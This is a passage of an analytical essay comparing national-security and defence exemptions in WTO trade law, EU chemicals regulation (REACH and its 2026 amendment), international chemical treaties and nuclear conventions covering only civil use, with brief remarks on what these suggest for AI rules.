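The United States argues that Article XXI applies to the TBT agreement anyway. In its *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2022), which summarizes its arguments in a case about goods from Hong Kong, the Office of the US Trade Representative points out that the WTO agreements form a single package. It argues that the TBT agreement elaborates on duties already in GATT, so it would make no sense for the exception to cover the basic duties but not the detailed ones. Hong Kong disagreed. An obvious reply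 is that negotiators who wanted the exception in the services and intellectual property agreements wrote it into them.

The panel called this a systemic issue as important as whether it could review security claims at all, but did not decide it, and it remains open. According to the WTO report on the case, the panel began with Hong Kong's claim under GATT, found a violation, and decided that a further finding under the TBT agreement would not change what the United States had to do.

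Whether GATT Article XXI applies to the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) affects who judges a government's security reasons for rejecting an international safety standard. If Article XXI applies, the government can rely on what "it considers necessary". Otherwise it has to defend its rule under Articles 2.2 and 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, where a panel can examine necessity for itself. The American position that Article XXI applies has some force in wartime, when it would be odd for an import ban to be lawful under GATT and a matching technical rule to be unlawful. But a panel would probably accept a serious wartime reason under the ordinary TBT test too, so governments would lose less without Article XXI than the United States suggests.

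### What "which it considers" covers

On a narrow reading of Article XXI(b), a member alone decides only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. On the widest reading, it decides everything in the provision, including whether there is an emergency, so the exception is entirely self-judging.

The United States defends the widest reading, mainly from the text. It argues that no panel can substitute its own views, because the member takes the action it "considers" necessary to protect "its" own interests. GATT's general exceptions, in Article XX, also use the word "necessary" but leave out "which it considers", and they bar arbitrary discrimination, which a panel has to assess. Elsewhere in WTO law, negotiators who wanted a member's judgement checked wrote that a party considers something to be so *and* a panel determines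 that it is. The United States treats the three circumstances as guidance for the member rather than limits that a panel enforces.

Russia took a similar view when Ukraine brought a case against it, but its objection was broader. It argued that the panel had no jurisdiction because the WTO was not designed to handle wars and insurrections, and because reviewing Russia's decisions would interfere in the affairs of a sovereign state. The United States, which took part as a third party, eventually accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said there were no legal criteria by which it could judge the claim. Under either position, the panel could not review Russia's decisions. The United States (2018) told WTO members the same about its own steel tariffs, saying a panel could find only that the United States had invoked Article XXI.

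The American reading would still leave other countries a remedy. A member that loses an expected benefit can bring a "non-violation" complaint without showing that anyone broke a rule. If it wins, the other side may keep its measure but should offer an adjustment, such as lower tariffs on something else. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, this is an escape clause that requires its user to give something up. That makes it a more serious proposal than an unconditional exemption, though it would work only if a functioning body could decide what adjustment is due.

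Ukraine, the European Union and China all supported review by a panel. Ukraine asked why the drafters would have listed separate circumstances if a member had total discretion. It also argued that such discretion would let a government accused of breaking a rule decide its own case. The European Union read "which it considers" as applying only to the word "necessary", so a panel could still determine whether there was a war or an emergency. Even on necessity, it wanted the government to explain itself and a panel to check that the explanation was plausible. China urged "extreme caution", however, and relied on the general duty to perform treaties in good faith.

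Both sides cite the drafters. At Geneva in July 1947, a Dutch delegate asked what "essential security interests" meant. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the clause, replied that an exception for anything relating to a member's security "would permit anything under the sun". He said the drafters had to leave some latitude without letting countries use security as cover for "measures which really have a commercial purpose". His example of an emergency was the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it controlled its imports and exports because of the fighting in Europe.

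That exchange shows fairly clearly that the drafters wanted limits. It is weaker evidence that they wanted a tribunal to enforce them, because the same delegate said nobody could deny a member's right in wartime to decide what its own security interests were. The panel in Russia's case found further support in the American delegation's internal papers, in which one official would rather have abandoned the charter than include an easy escape. The United States objects that one delegation's private papers are not part of a treaty's negotiating history, and also says the panel misread them.

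### The test in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*

After relations with Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing the Russian–Ukrainian border. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus and pass special checkpoints, and some goods could not cross Russia at all. Ukraine complained to the WTO in 2016. Russia relied entirely on Article XXI and did not try to show that the restrictions complied with the ordinary rules.

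The panel held that it could decide its own jurisdiction, and that the three circumstances would limit nothing if the invoking state alone decided whether they existed. It then considered five questions.

1. *Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?* A panel decides this objectively. The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability "engulfing or surrounding a state". Political or economic quarrels do not qualify unless they raise military or public-order concerns. Here the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.
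2. *Did the government act during the emergency?* This is also a question of fact. Russia had introduced its restrictions between November 2014 and July 2016, while the emergency continued.
3. *Has it said what essential security interests are at stake?* States generally define their own, but they must do so in good faith and cannot relabel a trade interest as a security one. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more specific the explanation must be. Russia had been evasive, at one point describing the situation as a "hypothetical question", but because this emergency was so close to war the panel found its account "minimally satisfactory".
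4. *Could the measure plausibly protect those interests?* It fails only if it is so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that the claim is implausible. Restrictions on traffic across an insecure border passed easily.
5. *Was the measure necessary?* The panel left this to Russia, since otherwise the words "which it considers" would have no effect.

Russia therefore won the case despite losing the argument about review. Its representative praised the report as well balanced, and Ukraine, the European Union, Canada, Mexico and others also welcomed the reasoning. The United States called the report seriously flawed, complaining that the panel had rejected the self-judging reading in two sentences and then built a defence that Russia never presented.

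The second American complaint is fair, and it shows how little the test can require of a state near a war. The panel also said it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. This kept the panel from having to rule on the annexation of Crimea, but it also lets a government create a crisis and then use it to invoke the exception.

### How later panels applied it

The four steel reports share a row here because the panels reached the same conclusion in each.

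| Case | What the government did | Emergency found? | Exception accepted? | What became of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Restricted Ukrainian goods in transit | Yes | Yes | WTO members adopted it |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) | Stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring lawyers and did not prosecute a pirate channel | Yes | For the lawyers only | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the parties later settled |
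| *US – Steel and Aluminium* (2022) | Imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium | No | No | The United States appealed |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | Made Hong Kong goods carry the mark "China" | No | No | The United States appealed |

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia broke off all diplomatic and economic relations with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A channel called beoutQ then began pirating the broadcasts of beIN, a Qatari sports network. Saudi rules against showing sympathy for Qatar kept beIN from finding a local lawyer, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirates.

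Qatar objected that Saudi Arabia was using its own decision to cut ties as proof of an emergency, and Japan called this reasoning circular. The panel nevertheless accepted that the complete break, together with the accusations of terrorism, amounted to an emergency. Denying beIN access to lawyers fitted a general policy of ending contact with Qataris, so it was at least plausible as a security measure.

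Tolerating piracy had no real connection to security, because prosecuting beoutQ would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with a Qatari. Football's governing bodies and other foreign rights holders, whom the piracy also harmed, had already supplied evidence. The panel rejected this measure but accepted another from the same crisis, which shows that a measure can fail even the lenient fourth question.

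The steel cases were further from war. President Trump imposed the tariffs in 2018 because, he said, imports threatened domestic industries on which national security depended. The United States insisted that the exception was self-judging, but towards the end of the proceedings it also argued that it had acted in an emergency (IELP Blog, *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, 2023). The emergency was apparently the world's excess capacity to make steel (IELP Blog, *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports*, 2022). The panels did not accept this argument. Kobayashi, a Japanese trade lawyer who analysed China's case, says that the panel required a situation at least comparable to war in gravity, and that it did so without expressly relying on the earlier reports.

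In 2020 the United States decided that China had destroyed Hong Kong's autonomy, and stopped letting Hong Kong's exports carry the mark "Hong Kong". A WTO panel compared the English text of Article XXI with the French and Spanish versions, which refer to grave international tension. It concluded that an emergency must be "of the utmost gravity", meaning a breakdown or near-breakdown in international relations. The United States did not meet this threshold. Many governments had condemned events in Hong Kong, but the United States still cooperated with the territory in several areas and traded with it largely as before. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, consider the threshold high and doubt that better evidence would have helped the United States meet it.

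This threshold may make the exception harder to use for a government that responds to a crisis with a narrow measure than for one that cuts every tie, even though the narrow measure does less damage to trade. Saudi Arabia's total break with Qatar helped to prove that there was an emergency, while continued trade with Hong Kong counted against the United States.

### Appeals to an empty tribunal

A panel report takes legal effect when WTO members adopt it, which is almost automatic because only a consensus against the report can block it. But if a party appeals, adoption has to wait for the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal. A losing government can therefore delay adoption indefinitely by appealing, which lawyers call "appealing into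 the void".

Saudi Arabia appealed in 2020. After diplomatic relations resumed, Qatar agreed to end the dispute, and in April 2022 it told the WTO that it would not seek adoption of the panel report. In January 2023 the United States appealed against the four steel reports and the Hong Kong report. Chaisse and Olaoye remark that it seems contradictory for the United States to appeal to a tribunal that it has itself paralysed.

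Third World Network reported that the steel panels had recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with GATT. The appeals stopped that recommendation from taking effect and prevented the winning countries from asking the WTO to authorise retaliation. The United States had already said that it would keep the marking rule. The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022) quoted a spokesman as saying that the United States would not "cede our judgment or decision-making over essential security matters to the WTO".

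Countries that retaliated without waiting for permission took a legal risk. China had answered the steel tariffs with extra duties on American goods, and in August 2023 another panel ruled that these duties broke WTO rules. South China Morning Post's *WTO finds China acted 'inconsistently' by imposing additional duties* reported that China blamed American unilateralism, while the United States accused China of retaliating with "sham 'safeguard' tariffs". China also appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which was no longer able to hear cases.

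### Tariffs and reform talks in 2025 and 2026

The rulings did not stop the United States from imposing tariffs on security grounds. In 2025 President Trump ended the exemptions that some countries had negotiated from the steel and aluminium tariffs, and raised the rates to 50% for most suppliers. He also used the same national-security statute to impose tariffs on cars, copper and timber. When Canada challenged the renewed steel and aluminium tariffs, the United States repeated that WTO panels could not review matters of national security.

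The United States has also tried to change the law. When it appealed in January 2023, it announced that it would seek an agreed interpretation of the exception, under which a non-violation complaint would be the only redress against a security measure. Such an interpretation formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members, and most members that commented on the Russian case had favoured review. In December 2025, the United States again maintained, in a paper on WTO reform, that each member must judge its own essential security.

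Members had a chance to take this up at their ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. They spent much of the first two days on reform, and a draft reform declaration circulated on 28 March, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14*. But the conference closed without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). It therefore left Article XXI unchanged and did nothing to revive the Appellate Body.

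Talks continue in Geneva. The WTO (2026) said that members at a meeting on 23 October had welcomed a shift towards more substantive discussion of decision-making, development, fair competition and the organisation's foundations. Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe are less hopeful. In Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a running history of the negotiations, they found no reported movement on reforming dispute settlement since December 2024.

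### Whether review restrains anyone

Review has changed how governments argue. Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar in any way during their case, but it defended its conduct using the test from the Russian case and said it had no problem with a good-faith requirement. After winning its own case, Russia supported objective review of emergencies as a third party in the Saudi case. Even the United States eventually argued that there was an emergency, which it would not have needed to do if it had been certain the exception was self-judging.

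There is much less evidence that review has changed what governments do. Neither the steel tariffs nor the marking rule ended because of the rulings. The United States did relax the tariffs for the European Union, Japan and Britain, but it negotiated those deals before the panels reported. The settlement in the Saudi case followed a wider diplomatic reconciliation, so the panel probably did little to bring it about. The rulings also cannot explain the decades of restraint before 2019, because no panel had yet interpreted the exception.

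An unadopted report may still make a measure more politically damaging for the government that imposed it, and it gives other governments reasoned grounds for complaint. For smaller countries, that is often not enough. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports* expresses doubt that Norway, Switzerland or Turkey would retaliate because of the steel rulings alone.

A domestic court had more effect than the WTO, because the US government had to obey its judgment but could set aside a WTO report by filing an appeal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down a separate set of tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. The court held that the law did not authorise tariffs, so it did not have to decide whether there was a real emergency. The steel tariffs, which rest on a different statute, stayed in force.

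Under an arrangement that began in 2020, some WTO members, including the European Union, China and Japan, let arbitrators hear appeals in place of the Appellate Body, so a ruling on security between two of them could become binding. The United States has not joined. Reviewable security exceptions for AI would face the same difficulty, because the states most likely to invoke them would have to accept in advance a ruling they could not block.

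## Defence exemptions from chemicals rules

Anyone seeking a defence exemption from the EU's chemicals rules has to ask for permission beforehand, and an official can refuse. Under trade law, a government that invokes a security exception acts first and explains itself later, if at all. Most European governments used to grant the chemicals exemptions sparingly, but in October 2026 the EU changed the wording of the rules so that they could grant them more freely.

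### What an exemption releases

REACH, which the EU adopted in 2006, covers almost every chemical substance that companies make in the EU or import into it. Companies must register their substances with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data. After a set date, they also need authorisation for each use of some of the most hazardous substances. Restrictions ban or limit particular uses of others. Suppliers of finished articles must tell customers if these contain more than a small concentration of a "substance of very high concern". A related law, CLP, covers the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals, and another covers biocidal products such as disinfectants and insecticides. All three laws apply to defence work, but they let member states grant defence exemptions.

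In Germany, a contractor to the armed forces applies to the forces' procurement office for an exemption from REACH, according to the European Defence Agency's *Germany*. That office checks the file, confirms the defence interest and adds a detailed statement on chemical safety. A second military office reviews the technical and legal case, and the defence ministry decides. The exemption can release the contractor from registration, authorisation, a restriction or certain notices. It normally covers a fixed quantity of one substance for one project, and the contractor may not use that quantity for anything else. Contractors can in principle request an exemption from all of REACH, but no contractor has ever done so.

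Every German applicant must still supply a chemical safety assessment, which is a substantial duty. But the ministry whose forces want the equipment also judges whether the assessment is good enough. Sweden separates these roles by having a defence inspectorate for health and the environment decide after consulting the civil chemicals agency, according to the European Defence Agency's *Sweden*. Only five named defence bodies can apply for exemption from registration, authorisation or restrictions. Companies can apply for exemption only from the duty to tell customers what an article contains.

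In France, the defence and labour ministers decide jointly on exemptions from CLP, and a request left unanswered for six months counts as refused. In an operational emergency, the defence minister may decide alone and inform the labour minister afterwards (French Business Law's *Article R4411-86 of the French Labour Code*). In Britain, Ministry of Defence policy requires exempt activities to keep arrangements at least as good as those the law requires, so far as is practicable.

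### How many exemptions governments have granted

Consultants who surveyed defence ministries and companies for the European Defence Agency (2016) found 101 exemptions from REACH in seven countries. Greece had granted 63 of them, Germany 15, Britain 10, Poland six, Finland and Norway three each, and Cyprus one. Nine countries had granted none, and the position in another twelve was unknown.

Some countries have since published newer figures. Those for Romania and Spain come from the European Defence Agency's *Romania* and *Spain*.

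| Country | Who decides | Usual duration | Granted by 2016 | Granted by the latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Defence and environment ministers together | 5 years | 0 | 0 (2023) |
| Germany | Defence ministry | Length of the project | 15 | 30 (2023) |
| Romania | Defence ministry | 1 year | 0 | 33, of which 7 in force (2026) |
| Spain | Defence ministry | 3 years | 0 | 3, of which 1 in force (2026) |
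| Sweden | Defence inspectorate, after consulting the chemicals agency | Case by case | 0 | 5 (2026) |

The total for these five countries rose from 15 to 71 under the old wording, so the wording did not prevent growth. Time limits did keep some exemptions from accumulating, since most of Romania's have lapsed. Romania also rejected ten applications for failing to meet its procedural rules, which suggests that its ministry does not approve applications automatically, although its decision procedure is classified.

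The counts measure decisions, so they give little indication of how much of a substance people handled or how many workers were exposed to it. One exemption may cover a few kilograms for a single project, while a 2010 Greek decision granted an exemption from the entire regulation.

### When a supply chain crosses borders

National experts drafting common guidance on defence exemptions agreed that each exemption is valid only in the country that grants it. If a Spanish company coated an aircraft part with a restricted substance, a German company used the same substance during assembly, and the Belgian air force used it for repairs, a Spanish exemption would cover only the coating. According to the European Defence Agency, German officials would take the Spanish decision into account but make their own assessment, and Belgian law does not recognise foreign exemptions at all. A refusal in any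 of the three countries could disrupt the aircraft's production or repair.

REACH does not clearly require this reading. One defence ministry pointed out to the consultants that the regulation's entry on dichloromethane, a solvent, lets states permit certain uses "on their territories", while the article on defence exemptions contains no such phrase. On that view, an exemption from one state should hold throughout the EU. Britain's rules partly adopted this approach while it was a member. Under *Part 3 Exemptions* (2014), a person was exempt in Britain once they had shown that another member state had exempted them in the interests of defence. But companies could then apply to the most lenient ministry, and every other country would have to accept its decision.

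The European Defence Agency, through which EU defence ministries cooperate, tried to narrow these differences with a voluntary code of conduct. The agency's *Member States adopt Code of Conduct on REACH* (2015) describes an accompanying framework that sets minimum standards for applications, to make exempt work as safe as work under REACH. Under the code, an exemption is a last resort, and a government should first examine whether the applicant could comply with REACH or switch to a safer substance. Governments also agreed to publish their procedures and to take voluntary steps towards acknowledging each other's exemptions.

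Norway and every participating member state except Poland signed up to the code. By November 2016, Norway and eight member states had procedures fully in line with it. The consultants thought complete alignment unlikely because national administrations differ too much. The code has made applications more alike, but companies still cannot get a single decision they can use everywhere.

A second code, adopted in 2022 for CLP, deals with this more directly. The European Defence Agency's *EDA Code of Conduct on Defence Exemptions from the EU Regulation* allows two or more governments to grant an exemption jointly, or to agree that one government's exemption will apply in all their territories. It is also voluntary, and France did not subscribe to it, according to the agency.

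Even if every country accepted a defence exemption, it would not oblige anyone to manufacture the substance. Many of the chemicals that armed forces use also have civilian uses, and most of the customers are civilian. If a restriction ends civil sales, the manufacturer may stop production or charge far more for the small quantities that defence companies order. The European Defence Agency made this point in *EDA's Input to the Public Consultation on Universal PFAS Restriction Proposal* (2023), when the EU was considering a general restriction on PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals. The agency asked for longer transition periods and specific derogations in the restriction itself, which would apply in every member state at once. Labayle, Lietzmann and colleagues (2021) examined other chemicals laws for the agency in *Study on the Impact of (other than REACH/CLP) European Chemical/Waste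 Regulations* and also found that exemptions would not guarantee long-term supply.

### How Article 2(3) changed

The old Article 2(3) of REACH let member states grant exemptions "in specific cases for certain substances". The new version shortens this to "for substances". Both versions require the exemption to be "necessary in the interests of defence".

Under the deleted wording, officials had to identify a specific case and substance. Without it, a government could exempt a whole line of work, such as ammunition production, in a single decision. Linklaters, a law firm, observes that states could exempt substances from virtually all EU chemicals requirements, even if those substances also have uses outside defence. The same change now applies to biocides and to CLP, where the exemption also covers explosive articles. A state that used the new power fully would come close to excluding defence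 work from these rules within its borders, rather than permitting exemptions case by case.

The new wording still does not settle whether an exemption is valid abroad, or what counts as defence rather than security. The 2016 study describes a research organisation that supplied the armed forces and the police with explosives for training sniffer dogs. One of the explosives needed an authorisation that nobody had applied for, and it was unclear whether a defence exemption could cover its use with police dogs. The new law's introductory recitals mention "defence-related security" interests, but Article 2(3) still mentions only defence.

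The European Commission proposed the change on 17 June 2025, in a package meant to speed up rearmament after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the proposal, the Commission complained that member states had used the exemption too restrictively, and blamed both the limit to specific cases and the agency's code of conduct. This is fairly good evidence that the code, though voluntary, had restrained governments, since the Commission had no reason to exaggerate its effect.

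The Commission did not assess the likely impact of the change. It said that it had no time, and that the changes were too targeted to need an assessment. The second reason is hard to accept for an amendment meant to broaden an exemption from health and environmental law.

According to the European Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry*, three parliamentary committees tried to limit exemptions to cases where they were "demonstrably necessary and proportionate". Applicants would have had to show that the exemption was essential for maintaining a defence capability. The committees also wanted exemptions to include measures to protect and monitor workers, including soldiers and contractors, and, where possible, checks on soil, water and air near defence sites.

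The committees also dealt with factories that make both civil and military goods. In general, the exemption would have covered only output made exclusively for defence. A state could have extended it to a production line's whole output if the company proved that civil and military production were technically inseparable, but not for substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction. This part of their position was more generous to industry than the rest because it would have let states exempt some civil goods.

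Negotiators agreed on a text in May 2026, and the Council of the EU published it in June. The text keeps the Commission's sentence for REACH word for word. It contains no separate proportionality test for exemptions, no duty to monitor workers or soil, and no rule for mixed production lines. A recital refers to the responsibility to balance defence needs with "a high level of protection of health and the environment". Courts use recitals to interpret EU laws, but recitals alone do not create duties. General EU law may fill part of the gap, because EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly and expect them to be proportionate.

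Parliament approved the text in September and the Council in October, according to *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026) from Europalov, a Norwegian tracker of EU legislation. The text became Regulation (EU) 2026/2382, which is dated 21 October and came into force on 23 November 2026.

### Readiness against protection

Supporters of the change mainly cite military readiness. Armed forces keep equipment for decades, and a new coating or propellant needs years of testing before anyone can rely on it. Chromates protect aircraft from corrosion, and the defence companies in the 2016 study had found no mature replacement for critical uses. Handling one substance and one project at a time is slow when a government wants to expand production quickly. This is a reasonable argument for faster decisions and for exempting similar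 cases as a group, but it does not explain why lawmakers dropped the conditions on worker protection, which need not have delayed production much.

Supporters also promise more legal certainty. Some governments had read the old wording cautiously, and three chemicals laws described the same exemption in different terms. Ministries can now be more confident that a broad exemption is lawful. Companies with suppliers in several countries gain less, since each government still makes its own decision and now has more options. On the day the Commission published its proposal, the defence agency's REACH officer still described the exemption as "a limited and temporary solution" (Michelin (2025), in *Challenges and perspectives for strengthening European military capabilities*).

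The main objection to these exemptions is about health. Defence companies reply that they use small quantities, often a few kilograms a year, and that trained staff handle them in controlled conditions. The 2016 survey gives this reply some support, because 59% of responding companies had added no new risk controls because of REACH, saying that older safety laws already required such controls. But the other 41% had improved their controls, and trade unions told the consultants that better information under REACH had helped to protect workers. Almost 79% of companies said that REACH had increased their research, much of it into safer substitutes. A company with a broad and lasting exemption would have less reason to continue that work. All these figures are self-reported, so they are better evidence that REACH had some effect than of how large the effect was.

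Protection may also become more uneven between countries. Germany always requires a chemical safety assessment, whereas Romania and Spain require one only in certain cases. The agency's framework still calls for one but is not binding, and the new Article 2(3) sets no minimum. Two workers doing the same job with the same carcinogen in different countries could therefore have quite different safeguards, which harmonisation was meant to prevent.

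### Arguing for defence needs before a ban

Governments cannot grant defence exemptions in this way for persistent organic pollutants, which stay in the environment for years and build up in living things. The 2001 Stockholm Convention bans or restricts these chemicals worldwide. After a government nominates a chemical, an expert committee assesses its risks and then considers control measures and possible exemptions. The convention's parties decide whether to list the chemical and on what terms. A party that accepts the listing can use only the exemptions in it, many of which expire after five years unless the parties extend them.

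A defence ministry therefore has to explain its needs early, to people outside its government, while experts are examining civil uses of the same chemical. The European Defence Agency's advice on PFAS describes how to do this in the EU. The ministry first seeks a derogation from the REACH restriction, which the EU can then carry into the international negotiations and its own law on these pollutants. That law took over exemptions from earlier REACH restrictions on PFOS and PFOA, two kinds of PFAS.

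An early proposal to restrict decaBDE, a flame retardant, in the EU exempted some uses but not military aircraft, and defence needs were added to the rules only later. The 2016 study warned that people outside the defence sector tend to forget military uses because they assume the defence exemption covers them. A broad domestic exemption can therefore leave armed forces unprepared for negotiations where that exemption has no effect.

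Regulation 2026/2382 could not change the treaty, so it instead requires the Commission and member states to take defence readiness into account when they assemble socio-economic information for the expert committee. The Commission had proposed this for all the information they submit at that stage, but lawmakers limited it to socio-economic information. Linklaters thinks the change may still make governments more reluctant to ban new substances. This is a drawback of negotiating exemptions in advance, because a military objection can weaken or delay a ban for everyone. But advance negotiation also lets other governments scrutinise each exemption before it is granted, which could suit AI rules too.

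### Mercury, halons and the American waiver

The 2013 Minamata Convention on Mercury takes almost the opposite approach. It bans the manufacture and trade of many products that contain mercury, but excludes "products essential for civil protection and military uses". The convention does not define "essential", and a government that relies on the exclusion need not register or renew it. By contrast, a country that needs more time to phase out a listed product, such as mercury thermometers, must enter its exemption in a public register. That exemption lasts five years and can be extended once.

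The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has no general military exemption. This mattered to armed forces, which used halons to put out fires in tanks, ships and aircraft. In 1992 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing halons by the start of 1994. A country could ask for further production only for an essential use, which had to be necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and have no feasible alternative. The country also had to show that existing and recycled stocks could not meet the need. In 1993 the parties concluded that developed countries needed no new halon for essential uses in 1994, partly because existing stocks were sufficient.

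Armed forces could accept this because the protocol limits production and trade but not use. The US defence department built up a reserve of halon for equipment it could not convert, and other countries kept their own stocks. Russia later obtained temporary permission to keep producing one type of halon, and stopped in 2000. Military use has declined much more slowly than production. EU rules of 2010 allowed halon in some military vehicles and ships until 2040.

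In the United States, section 22 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 obliges the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive a requirement of the Act if the president determines that a waiver is necessary in the interest of national defence. Because the EPA cannot refuse, the waiver is self-judging in practice. The EPA must keep a written record of the reasons for the waiver, which a judge can examine in private. It must also publish a notice of the waiver or, if publication would itself harm national defence, inform the armed services committees of Congress.

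Since 2016 the same law has also allowed the EPA, when it restricts a chemical, to exempt a particular use if compliance would significantly disrupt national security. The EPA must publish its analysis, set a time limit and attach any conditions needed to protect health. This exemption resembles the Stockholm approach more than the presidential waiver does, because the case for a military exemption is considered in the public process that produces the rule.

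### Which rules kept exemptions small

The evidence is strongest for the halon rules. Production is easy to measure, the parties had to approve any exception, and developed countries other than Russia had no special allowance for their armed forces when they stopped making halons for fire protection. Stockpiles made this possible, however, and many regulated activities involve nothing that can be stockpiled in the same way.

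The old REACH exemption remained fairly small, judging by the counts and the Commission's complaint. This was partly because governments showed restraint, and partly because companies had little reason to apply for an exemption that the next country might not recognise, or that might cover a substance nobody would still sell. Greece's 63 exemptions show how far one government could depart from the others under the same wording.

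Most of the evidence on the Stockholm Convention comes from the text of its rules. An exemption for aircraft parts, for example, may cover both civil and military aircraft, which makes the military share hard to measure. Governments do not have to report their use of the Minamata exclusion, so nobody can say with confidence how large it is. Use of the American waiver is also hard to measure, because the public may never learn of the most sensitive waivers.

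Counting exemptions may become a poor way to judge REACH too. If a government replaces thirty exemptions for individual projects with one for all defence production, its total will fall even though more activity is exempt.

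## Nuclear treaties that cover only civil use

Most nuclear treaties cover only civil plants or peaceful uses, so a military reactor is exempt from the day it starts up. No government has to apply for the exemption, give reasons or register it. By contrast, an EU government that exempts its armed forces from a chemicals rule has to make a decision, and such decisions can at least be counted.

### Where each treaty stops

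The table compares four conventions on nuclear safety and security.

| Convention | What it covers | Does it reach military activity? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety (1994) | Civil nuclear power plants on land | No |
| Spent fuel and radioactive waste, known as the Joint Convention (1997) | Spent fuel from civil reactors and waste from civil uses | Only if a state declares the material or moves it permanently into a civil programme |
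| Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (1980, amended 2005) | Theft of material in peaceful use and, since 2016, sabotage of peaceful facilities | No |
| Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | Accidents that may spread radiation to another country | Yes, for reactors and their fuel; notice of weapons accidents is voluntary |

The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies to any "land-based civil nuclear power plant" and to the fuel and waste facilities on the same site that serve it. The word "civil" excludes reactors that make plutonium for weapons, "land-based" excludes reactors on all ships and submarines, including Russia's civil icebreakers, and "power plant" excludes research and training reactors, whoever owns them. The convention does not define "civil", so it is less clear whether it covers a power reactor that a government builds on land under its defence authority.

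The most conspicuous exemption for military operators is from the duty of regulatory independence. A government must keep the body that regulates a civil plant effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. A navy that both runs reactors and checks their safety would struggle to meet an equivalent rule.

The IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997) is more flexible because a government can bring military fuel or waste under it by declaring that material. The convention also applies automatically once the material moves permanently into an exclusively civil programme. Waste in a store that a navy shares with a power company probably stays outside the convention. Governments can also choose whether to declare spent fuel at civil reprocessing plants, so the option is not a special concession to armed forces.

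The preamble adds that excluded military material "should be managed in accordance with the objectives stated in this Convention". Critics can cite this as an agreed standard, though it creates no duty. They have no such standard to cite for military reactors.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material deals with theft and sabotage rather than accidents. It originally covered only civil material in international transport. According to NTI, an American non-profit that tracks nuclear treaties, the negotiating states thought physical protection should remain a domestic matter. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed their minds about civil material, and in 2005 they agreed an amendment that extends the convention to its domestic use, storage and transport. The amendment came into force in 2016.

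The amended convention still does not cover military nuclear material. The amendment also excludes any facility that contains such material, so one military store can exempt a whole site that has both civil and military uses.

### The duty to warn other countries

Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Its scope is much wider than that of treaties covering only civil use. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", without distinguishing civil from military. On an ordinary reading, that includes a reactor in a submarine. The convention also covers fuel factories, waste facilities and the transport and storage of nuclear fuel.

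The duty begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must then notify the countries at risk at once, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time and nature of the accident, and its exact location "where appropriate". As information becomes available, it must also report the cause, the size and content of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Affected countries can ask for further information.

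The convention's list includes reactors but does not clearly include nuclear warheads. Under Article 3, states may give notice of accidents outside the list, but they don't have to. The convention never mentions weapons, although the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states all declared that they would report weapons accidents too.

Armed forces can accept this duty because it requires very little of them in normal times. It doesn't subject their reactors to inspections or standards, and a government can supply details in confidence. Like due regard in aviation, the duty protects outsiders without regulating the military activity itself. Its main weakness is that the government responsible makes the first judgement about whether a release could matter abroad. Parties may also opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice,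 so another country may have no court in which to challenge a late warning.

### The Jason reactor

The 1957 treaty that created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has no general clause on whether it covers military activity. In 2005 the European Court of Justice had to decide the question in a dispute over a very small reactor.

Britain's defence ministry ran the Jason reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996 to train personnel and do research for the navy's nuclear submarines. Jason produced 10 kilowatts, roughly what four electric kettles use. When Britain dismantled it, the European Commission asked for information about the waste disposal plan, and Britain refused.

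The Commission relied on Article 37 of the treaty, which requires each member state to provide "general data relating to any plan for the disposal of radioactive waste", so that the Commission can determine whether the plan could contaminate another member state's water, soil or air. The Commission then has six months to give an opinion. The article does not require member states to provide reactor designs or details of naval operations.

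As summarised by InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, the Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation is an indivisible aim. It reasoned that waste poses the same danger to a neighbouring country whether it comes from a hospital or a naval college, so the duty had to cover every source. The words "any plan" support this argument, which is persuasive for Article 37. But accepting it would also bring nuclear weapons plants under the treaty's other health rules, and the treaty has no general security exception that governments could invoke.

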